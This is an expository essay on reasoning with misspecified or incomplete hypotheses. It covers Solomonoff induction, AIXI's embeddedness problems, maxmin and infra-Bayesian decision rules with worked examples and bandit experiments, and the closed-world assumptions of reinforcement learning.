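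The true process never assigns the data more than 2^(K(μ)) times the probability that the agent assigned. The agent's errors must therefore shrink, because otherwise this ratio would eventually exceed its limit. For mixtures of this kind, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) bounds the expected total of the agent's squared errors, and here the bound is K(μ) × ln 2. If the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most 693. Each toss on which the agent's probability of heads is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, counting the errors for both heads and tails. The agent can therefore make errors that large on no more than about 35,000 tosses on average, however long it observes.

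This strong guarantee covers the coin with a bias of 0.45, the alternating coin and any other pattern a program could produce, even if nobody thought of the pattern beforehand. But it limits only the total error, which may be little help to an agent that has to decide now.

One difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose two agents have watched a coin land heads 100 times and are comparing two hypotheses, that it always lands heads and that it switches to tails after the 100th toss. In the first agent's language, the program for "always heads" is 15 bits shorter than the program for the switch, so this agent favours "always heads" by 2¹⁵, or 32,768 to 1. The second agent's language has a short command for the switch, which reverses the odds. Both hypotheses fit the 100 tosses perfectly, so the data can't change either agent's odds, and the agents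 make opposite forecasts for the next toss.

Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. The agent that is wrong about the 101st toss will therefore learn from it, and the guarantee holds for both agents. However, the constant can be as large as we like, because we can design a machine with a short command for any process we choose. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis, but the agent's early forecasts still depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

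A more serious problem is that no computer can calculate this prior's predictions. No procedure can separate the programs that keep producing predictions forever from those that eventually get stuck, so Solomonoff's sum must include both. The programs that get stuck leave some probability unassigned, so the agent's probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Researchers have sometimes interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent will die. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it can be interpreted just as naturally as complete ignorance, which would replace the agent's single distribution with a set of them.

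A real agent could use a computable approximation, but every computable approximation fails on some computable process. For any predictor that runs on a computer, we can build a process that always produces whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely. This process is computable because the predictor is. At every step, however much data it has seen, the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the symbol that appears.

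Approximation also weakens the guarantee for processes that the predictor can represent. Suwandi considers a model that is trained to imitate an ideal mixture and predicts worse than the mixture by an average of η bits per training episode. For a true process with a 20-bit program, the limit on the ideal mixture's total squared error is about 14. If η is only 0.001, the limit for the trained model rises to about 1,480, because a model with a small average shortfall can still predict much worse on processes that are rare in training. The limit rises to about 14,600 if the agent reaches some situations ten times as often as the training data did. A planning agent may well do so, because it tends to choose acts for which its model is too optimistic. Suwandi proves that the extra error can be of this order for infinitely many processes.

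### An agent inside the world it models

An agent with unlimited computing power can still have a prior that leaves out the true environment. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment its prior covers, so the prior leaves out every world that contains AIXI.

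A physical agent faces a similar limit for a simpler reason. If it has n bits of memory and the world contains those bits and at least one more, the world has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states and the agent's memory has only 2ⁿ, so the agent can't keep a complete record of the world's state. It might still store a short program for the world's laws, and this program could even include the agent's own code. But the agent couldn't always use the program to predict its own behaviour. For example, if it is built to forecast its next act and then do something else, its forecast will always be wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes such limits as a reason to replace complete hypotheses with partial ones and judge acts by their worst case.

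Wyeth and Hutter ask what happens if AIXI treats its own actions as part of the data it has to predict. They consider a simple environment where each reward, 0 or 1, equals the action just before it. For some sequences of actions that no program can produce, the universal mixture never reliably learns this rule. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem when the environment is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose those actions, so the failure may never occur in practice.

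The fix suggests that an agent may not need to consider any hypothesis that is correct about the whole world. It can learn that the reward copies the act even though it has no correct hypothesis about where the acts come from. Kusum proves a broader version of this for a different universal predictor. If part of the world obeys computable limits on the probability of the next observation, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach those limits, whatever happens in the rest of the world. This helps an agent in a world too complex to model fully, provided it can learn the part that matters for its decisions.

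The problem of self-reference is hardest when several agents try to predict one another. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some positive probability to how the others actually play. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to meet. Suppose each player's prior includes every strategy that a computer can follow. Working out the best response to that prior is harder than following any strategy in it, so a player who manages to do so is using a strategy that the other players' priors leave out. Adding these harder strategies to the priors makes the best response harder still.

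Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. A program could therefore query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any fixed answer would be false, because the program would always output 0 if the answer were always yes, and 1 if it were always no. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

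Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. Each player's hypotheses can therefore include the strategies the other players use. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. If the game is also unknown, the proof requires players to use Thompson sampling instead, in which a player draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as though it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a related result for agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour.

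These results refute the claim that a Bayesian can never have a consistent model of a world that contains agents like itself, but they don't give a real agent such a model. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it can't tell how close it has come, so an agent with a deadline can't know whether to trust the current answer. Wyeth and Hutter call reliance on unlimited computation the main serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. The agents must also come from the class that the oracle covers, and nothing guarantees that the other agents in the real world do.

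### Which failures belong to Bayes' rule

We can separate problems caused by Bayes' rule from problems caused by a limited list of hypotheses by giving the same hypotheses and data to a learner that doesn't use the rule. A statistician who picked whichever of 0.2 and 0.6 fits the tosses better would also choose 0.6 and lose the same bets. An instructor who estimated the effects of praise and criticism by ordinary regression would get the same numbers as a Bayesian instructor. The process that always produces the less likely symbol defeats every predictor a computer can run, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. These failures come from the lists, the way the agents gathered data, or the limits of computation.

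The curve problem is different, because SafeBayes predicted well with the same models and data. That failure comes from ordinary conditioning, although some non-Bayesian methods fail in the same way. The scale is a milder case. A statistician who estimated the size of the errors from the readings would get an interval of the right width, but so would a Bayesian who treated the size as unknown instead of fixing it at 1 gram.

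In the coin example, the fault in conditioning is the odds of 82,000 to 1 it produces, not its choice of 0.6. Like the food inspector's probabilities for her two kinds of kitchen, these odds hold only if one of the listed hypotheses is true, and the agent can't tell from them that neither is. If the coin did land heads 60% of the time, 18 heads in 30 tosses would be a typical result, and the odds in favour of 0.6 would be about 95,000 to 1. An agent that kept only its posterior could hardly distinguish this situation from the one in the example, although on average it would win 20% of each stake in this one and lose 10% in the example.

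## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

The agent that became nearly certain its coin favoured heads could not doubt both of its hypotheses at once. It could instead have assumed only that the probability of heads lay between 0.4 and 0.6. An even bet on either heads or tails could then lose as much as 20% of the stake on average, so an agent that judges each bet by its least favourable probability would refuse both.

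These theories replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Economists designed them to handle ambiguity, as in Ellsberg's urn. Some AI researchers now use them for agents whose hypotheses are all false.

### Maxmin expected utility

The best-known version comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, value an act f by its lowest expected utility over a credal set C:

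J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

The agent chooses the act with the highest J. The set C is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members.

This rule yields the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because bet A (red) has a higher worst-case chance of winning than bet B (black), and bet D (black or yellow) has a higher one than bet C (red or yellow). An agent that is sure the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls makes the same choices, so the set needn't include every possible mixture of balls.

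To allow this, Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and some third act h to a coin toss between g and h. Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might reject this. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case. But a coin toss between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is a constant act, which has the same consequence in every state and so can't offset the uncertainty in f or g. They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either.

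An agent whose preferences satisfy these two conditions and the usual ones, such as transitivity and completeness, chooses as if it were maximising J. Its choices determine C uniquely, unless it is indifferent between all options. Like Savage's prior, C need not match the evidence.

A more cautious rule ranks f above g only if f has the higher expected utility under every distribution in C. That leaves A and B unranked, because some urns favour A and others favour B. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this rule with maxmin. It calls a choice objectively rational when every distribution supports it, and subjectively rational when its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. On this view, maxmin is a way to decide when the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

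### Two alternatives to maxmin

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control from engineering. Their agent starts with one model Q and imagines an opponent who picks the least favourable distribution P but incurs a penalty for moving away from Q. The value of an act is the minimum over P of E_P[u] + θ × D(P‖Q), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a larger θ means more trust in Q. Before any alarm, the maintenance agent's probability of wear is 0.2. With θ = 200, the opponent raises that probability to 0.29, and running the pump counts as a loss of about 24. Stopping counts as a loss of 30, so the agent still runs the pump. With θ = 50, the opponent raises the probability to 0.65, running counts as a loss of about 41, and the agent stops. The penalty is infinite for any P that gives positive probability to a state Q excludes, so the opponent can never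 introduce such a state.

In the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, the agent assigns a probability to each distribution and averages a curved function φ of the expected utilities. Suppose the agent thinks Ellsberg's urn holds either no black balls or 60, with equal probability, and φ is the square root. Bets A, B, C and D then score 0.58, 0.41, 0.79 and 0.82, so the agent again prefers A to B and D to C. A straighter φ makes the agent less averse to ambiguity, whereas maxmin always uses the worst distribution in its set. But the smooth model needs a precise probability for each possible urn, and many people turned to credal sets because they doubted that such numbers could be justified.

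### Changing plans and paying to avoid information

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists find absurd. One of their examples is aversion to free information, which bets C and D illustrate.

Suppose someone has chosen D and will learn whether the ball is yellow before she learns its exact colour. If it is yellow, C and D both pay $100. If it isn't, C pays on red and D pays on black. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she conditions every distribution in her set on that fact. The chance of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3, so her worst case is better with C, and she wants to switch.

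She can foresee this. If she hears the news, she will in effect end up with C, which is worth $33 to her in advance (if she values money in proportion to its amount). Without the news, she will keep D, which is worth $67. She should therefore pay up to $33 not to hear the news.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that plans stay consistent if the credal set is rectangular. For Ellsberg's urn, this means the set must include every combination of an allowed chance of yellow and an allowed chance of red given "not yellow". One such combination, a 2/3 chance of yellow and a 1/3 chance of red given "not yellow", gives red a probability of 1/9, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. With the enlarged set she also prefers C to D from the start, so the theory no longer predicts the choice it was meant to explain.

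Another difficulty, called dilation, is that evidence can widen a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent's probability that a valve is worn lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An engineer who has seen both says "match" if the coin shows heads and the valve is worn, or tails and the valve is sound, and "mismatch" otherwise. After "match", the probability of heads equals the probability that the valve was worn, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. After "mismatch", it has the same range. A bet that pays $100 on heads had an expected value of $50 before the report, and either report lowers its worst-case expected value to $10.

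This is a defensible description of belief. The report ties the coin to a valve that the agent knows little about, and the wide range reflects this. Each distribution in the set also updates normally. One that gives wear a probability of 0.8 changes the probability of heads to either 0.8 or 0.2, and the average is still 0.5. The decision rule causes the trouble, because an agent that looks only at the worst case would pay up to $40 to prevent the engineer from speaking.

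### How much caution, and about what?

The AI researcher Nate Soares objected to maxmin on different grounds. In *Knightian Uncertainty* (2014), he argues that the rule doesn't protect an agent in the worst case. It is defensive about one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. He describes a game in which a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and has to open drawer A or drawer B. With jackpots chosen for illustration, the drawers might hold these bets:

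| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,600 | $10 for certain |

Drawer A has an expected value of $5 in box 1 and $6 in box 2. A maxmin agent that values money in proportion to its amount compares the lowest expected value of each drawer, $5 for drawer A and $2 for the other, and opens drawer A. It then loses $1,000 in 99% of cases.

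Soares thinks caution belongs in the utility function, where a large loss can count for more than an equal gain. That is a good answer to anyone who adopts maxmin to avoid ruinous bets. But a maxmin agent has a utility function too, and if that function gives enough weight to losing $1,000, the agent will open drawer B. The game shows that ambiguity aversion can't replace risk aversion, but an agent might still have reason for both.

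He also imagines a tennis match that has already finished. You think your probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If you apply maxmin to those two probabilities, you will refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of your choice, because whichever player you choose, one of the probabilities makes losing certain. A defender of maxmin can reply that you should toss a coin to choose the player, which gives you an even chance of winning whoever won the match. This works if you can commit to the result, but once the coin has picked a player, the worst case is again a certain loss, and you will want to back out.

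A broader objection concerns which kinds of uncertainty maxmin should be applied to. If C contains every possible distribution, maxmin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. The maintenance agent would stop the pump forever, since running it could cost 100 and stopping it costs 30. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that people sometimes can't assign probabilities and that eliminating the worst case is then tempting, but it warns that this rule has serious problems.

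If C is smaller, the agent has to decide where C ends. An agent whose probability of wear ranges from 0.15 to 0.29 should run the pump, while one whose range ends at 0.31 should stop it. Someone who can't justify an exact prior of 0.2 will find it no easier to justify an exact boundary. Sometimes a known fact sets the boundary, as with the 60 balls in Ellsberg's urn. In other cases the agent can check whether any reasonable boundary would change its decision, but a Bayesian can do the same with a prior.

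Soares is only partly right that a maxmin agent has to play defensively forever, however favorable its environment proves to be. If the agent's prior probability that the valve is worn ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, three silent readings lower the top of the range to 0.12, and the agent runs the pump. The range shrinks because the valve's condition is fixed and the agent can learn it from the readings.

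The claim does hold when the unknown quantity may change from round to round. Aryal and colleagues tested such a case with two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both afresh before every pull. A maxmin agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, even if the first has paid better for thousands of rounds. That is sensible if the mechanism is trying to lure the agent into a switch, and wasteful if it isn't. (A Bayesian with a uniform prior over these ranges would also choose the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse in this test had priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed range.)

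### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to misspecified priors. The theory combines credal sets with an update rule that keeps plans consistent.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that may describe only part of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects respond when the robot moves them. People are harder to predict and may react to how the robot has treated them before, so the hypothesis gives only a set of distributions for their behaviour. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set at each step, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis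 is true if the actual distribution is always in the set.

The agent values a plan under a hypothesis by its lower expectation, which is the lowest expected reward over that hypothesis's set of probabilities. It can still assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Suppose a plan has a lower expectation of 10 under one hypothesis and 40 under another. An agent that gives the hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 values the plan at 13, while an agent with no basis for such probabilities combines the two sets into one and values the plan at 10.

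The update is the main departure from earlier theories. In the finite version that Aryal and colleagues use, each member of the set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan with reward f at λ × E_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, each member changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μL keeps only the probability of histories in which L happens. The added term is the reward g that the agent's plan would have earned in the histories L rules out, weighted by their probability. Ordinary conditioning discards that reward, while the infra-Bayesian update adds it to the offset.

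We can apply this to the woman who chose D and has just learned that the ball isn't yellow. Both bets would have paid $100 on yellow, so for each possible urn we carry forward $100 times its chance of yellow.

| Black balls in the urn | Carried forward from yellow | C: add $100 × chance of red | D: add $100 × chance of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $67 | $100 | $67 |
| 30 | $33 | $67 | $67 |
| 60 | $0 | $33 | $67 |
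| Worst case | | $33 | $67 |

These are the values she gave the bets at the start, so she keeps D and has no reason to avoid the news. The same method removes the harm from dilation, because an agent that planned to keep its bet on heads still keeps it after either report.

The last step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every history is worth 1. If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every plan's value, and rescaling removes it, leaving ordinary conditioning. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where an infra-Bayesian agent whose set had one member made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

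Consistency has a drawback, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein also pointed out for earlier rules of this kind. If both bets had paid nothing on yellow, as A and B do, the woman would choose red instead of black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. She has the same evidence and the same choice between red and black in both cases, but her decision depends on what she would have won on a colour that she knows didn't come up. To an economist this looks like the sunk-cost fallacy. Her defender can say that she chose a policy for the whole game and that the part about yellow was protecting her against some of the possible urns. That is a good reason to have made the plan, but it is less clear why she should stick to it once she knows the ball isn't yellow, if her current beliefs imply that she could do better by switching.

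### What the guarantees require

Regret usually measures how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done if it had known the truth. The infra-Bayesian theorems use an easier standard. Let V* be the highest lower expectation that any act has under a true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is then

R_T = T × V* − E[total reward].

An agent with low regret earns about as much per round as someone who knew the true hypothesis and always prepared for the worst case it allowed. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved bounds on regret for problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and observes the outcome. Appel and Kosoy improved these bounds and also covered reinforcement learning in separate episodes. In both settings, regret after T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round is about 0.01 after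 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a class of problems that a learner can solve in polynomial time with regret of about √T over T rounds. In these problems, the reward is linear in the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. The paper also shows that several small extensions are NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

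A simpler learner in the same paper estimates the set of average outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for each arm, starting with a very small set. It picks the arm whose worst allowed outcome looks best, plays it for a long block of rounds (10,000 if the game lasts a million), and averages the results. If the average falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. The learner may never discover everything the hypothesis allows, but it loses nothing by missing outcomes that the environment never produces.

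These guarantees weaken realizability by allowing hypotheses to be vague, but one of the agent's hypotheses must still be true. A vague hypothesis guarantees little reward. If the only true one allows anything to happen, V* may be zero and the guarantee is empty. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, so it helps to include precise hypotheses along with vague ones. The theorems also assume that the agent starts afresh in every round or episode, so they don't cover a mistake that ruins all later rounds. And they assume that the agent knows every possible outcome, and the reward for each, before it begins.

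### The trap experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple decision problems and compared it with Bayesian agents in a game with a trap. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky.

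| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 65% | 610 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior has very high regret in risky worlds, and choosing arms by Thompson sampling barely reduces it. A Bayesian with the right prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's, because the infra-Bayesian agent keeps avoiding an arm that is usually harmless.

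The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull. An agent that kept pulling that arm until a catastrophe occurred would have one in about 63% of runs, close to the 65% in the table. Each pull of the higher-reward arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one, so an agent that knows which arm has the higher reward should avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that had no idea which kind of world it was in, and gave each a probability of 1/2, would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The large difference in the table depends on the Bayesian agent being nearly certain that a risky world was safe.

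The experiment also tests a bad prior over a complete list of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues told every agent beforehand that the world was either safe or risky, and what the trap would do. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses included only safe worlds would have had no reason to avoid the arm with the higher reward.

### Can a credal set represent unawareness?

Replacing a single prior with a set of priors doesn't add any states to an agent's model, so a maintenance agent whose model leaves out a cracked casing still can't assign a probability to one.

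Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can do better, because they don't have to mention causes. "Stopping the pump never leads to a loss of more than 30" is true whether the fault is a cracked casing, a jammed bearing or one that nobody has thought of, as long as stopping is harmless in each case, so the agent can rely on it without a list of faults. But if stopping the pump floods the building, the hypothesis is false, and the agent needs another one that allows for a loss of that size. A partial hypothesis can cover causes that the agent hasn't conceived of only if it puts a correct limit on the loss they can lead to.

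Anthony DiGiovanni applies sets of probabilities to unawareness more directly. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises an argument he developed in a series of posts the year before, about people who want to benefit everyone impartially, including those in the distant future, but are unaware of most consequences of their acts. He adds a catch-all to the listed hypotheses, divides each hypothesis into more specific versions, and gives each version a value. He then considers many probability distributions over the versions, and calls one act better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

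One of his examples is research on keeping AI systems under human control. He supposes that it lowers the chance of rogue AI determining the future by 2 percentage points, raises the chance of benevolent humans determining it by 1 point, and slightly changes the chances of the remaining possibilities. On his scale, the research has a net value of +0.0058 if the benevolent humans' future is worth 2.0, and −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. He thinks we can't rule out either estimate of that future's worth, so we should suspend judgement about whether the research does good overall.

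This method gives unlisted possibilities a range of values, but the agent has to set the limits of that range without knowing what the possibilities are. If it sets no limit on the harm that an unlisted consequence might do, every act has the same unlimited worst case, and neither maxmin nor DiGiovanni's rule can rank them. If the agent does set a limit, that number may determine the decision, even though the agent has little evidence for it.

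Some critics reply that the argument proves too much, because people eat sandwiches even though they are unaware of some of the ways a sandwich might harm them. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. This difference is real but one of degree, and it suggests that an agent with a good record in a familiar setting can justify a fairly narrow range.

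Another reply treats unawareness as unfinished calculation. A chess player who overlooks a pinned knight already has all the relevant facts and hasn't worked out what they imply. Suppose an agent currently thinks one act is better than another by v, can't predict which way further thought will move that estimate, and expects the squares of all later changes to add up to R. A standard inequality then limits the probability that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking to

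1 / (1 + v²/R).

If v is 10 and R is 25, the probability is at most 0.2. The agent can estimate R from how much its conclusions have changed during recent thinking, much as a chess program searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. This works only if the most important considerations come up early. The reply also covers only possibilities that follow from what the agent already knows. For example, the maintenance agent could calculate forever with a model of the valve without arriving at the idea of a casing.

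## Closed-world assumptions in machine learning

The maintenance agent failed because engineers gave it a model that left out the casing. Many modern systems instead learn from examples or from trial and error, so they might discover the casing themselves, depending on what their training contained. A learning method makes a closed-world assumption when it relies on everything the system encounters in use being like what it encountered in training.

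### What a Markov decision process fixes

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the highest expected return

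G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

| Part | In the pump example | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| States | Valve worn, valve sound | Nothing else about the pump affects what happens next |
| Transitions | A sound valve has a 1% chance of wearing out each day | The chance never changes |
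| Reward | Running with a worn valve loses 100 | Somebody has priced every result correctly |
| Deployment | Pumps like those in training | No new kind of pump or fault appears |

The theory assumes only that the transition probabilities exist and stay the same. The agent doesn't need to know them, and many methods never estimate them. Chris Watkins's Q-learning, for example, learns the value of each action in each state from experience. The proof that it finds the best policy requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, which is impossible if one of those actions destroys the pump.

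Researchers have relaxed the model in many ways. In a partially observable process, the agent can't see the state directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. In a bounded-parameter process, the designer gives ranges for the transition probabilities, much like a credal set. Both processes still include only the states that the designer listed.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that assumptions like these have led the whole field to neglect Knightian uncertainty. They use the term for unforeseen possibilities, not for known possibilities without probabilities. By their definition, an agent is robust to this uncertainty if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee.

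Some of their criticisms concern time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts for only 0.43 today, so the agent would accept it in exchange for an immediate gain of 1. Moving γ closer to 1 extends the horizon but slows learning. Methods that maximise average reward avoid discounting, but they often assume ergodicity, which here implies that the agent can recover from any mistake. Training is also usually divided into separate episodes. A robot may then learn to save a second by wearing out its motor, because each episode starts with a new one.

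Another criticism is that developers train one agent and release many copies. Suppose an operator runs 500 driverless cars, each with a 1 in 500 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one car fails each day. If the cause is a rare kind of weather that makes every car fail, all 500 fail together about once every 500 days. The expected reward per car is the same in both cases, so maximising it does not favour the first.

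### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues illustrate their main point with an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. The agent then finds a species it has never seen, whose cap measurements resemble those of edible ones. A neural network will tend to classify the mushroom as edible, because it generalises from similar examples. Lehman and colleagues think an agent in an open world should probably leave the mushroom alone.

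Expected utility can explain that caution. If a meal has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of −1,000, the agent should eat only when the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. At 0.98, eating has an expected utility of about −19. But if every similar mushroom in training was edible, the network may give a probability of 0.9999, and eating then appears to have an expected utility of about 0.9. That probability is reliable only if the new mushroom comes from the same population as the old ones, just as the coin agent's enormous odds were reliable only if one of its hypotheses was true.

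A Bayesian can do better by treating the mushroom as a member of a different class, species new to the agent. If one in fifty of those has proved deadly, the probability that the mushroom is safe is 0.98, and the agent doesn't eat it. This works if the agent notices that the species is new and has some record of earlier new species. Lehman and colleagues add that the agent must also choose a response that suits the situation. For instance, stopping is a safe reaction to something strange in a car park, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

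### Many tasks and many disturbances

One response is to train an agent on so many tasks that it learns how to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 pumps with different rates of wear and false alarms. The agent that does best in this training uses its first few actions to find out which sort of pump it has, then does whatever worked on similar pumps. Lehman and colleagues point out that such an agent never needs to learn a new skill, because it has already practised everything the tasks require. In Bayesian terms, the range of simulated pumps is the prior, and the agent conditions on the results of its first few actions. The engineers now have to foresee every kind of task instead of every state.

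Robust and safe reinforcement learning have a similar limit. An experimenter can add noise to the sensors, vary the friction, or penalise policies that do badly in the worst case, but has to choose the noise, the range of friction and the cases considered. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. The mussel had to survive among unfamiliar species, which required more than tolerance of noisy inputs.

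In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on versions of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then made small changes to the game, such as raising the paddle or putting a wall in the middle, without retraining the agent. It played poorly, though a person would adjust to either change almost at once. A program that had learned rules of cause and effect between objects did much better, but its designers had specified which parts of the screen were objects, and most of the changes only rearranged familiar kinds of object.

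### Evolution's discarded bets

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Developers collect many problems, add the ones they can imagine, train a single policy on all of them and release it. Evolution follows what they call diversify-and-filter. It keeps producing different ways of living, and events remove those that fail. They attribute its robustness to four things:

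- Lineages have to persist over very long periods.
- New variants keep appearing.
- Each species creates new problems for others.
- Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

The filtering half of this is mathematically the same as Bayes' rule. If a variant makes up a share x of a population and leaves f offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

x × f / (average offspring across the population).

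Selection reweights each variant's share of a population by its number of offspring, just as conditioning reweights each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood. Neither process can create a candidate that is missing. Unlike Bayesian updating, evolution also includes mutation, which adds new candidates without anyone having listed them.

Variety also protects a population much better than it protects any one member. Suppose each of 100 lineages has a 10% chance of surviving some catastrophe. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, although we should expect 90 to die. If they all share the same weakness, the chance that all die is 90%. This is a good argument against releasing thousands of identical agents. But variety offers little to the owner of one pump, whose building can still flood even if ten others stay dry.

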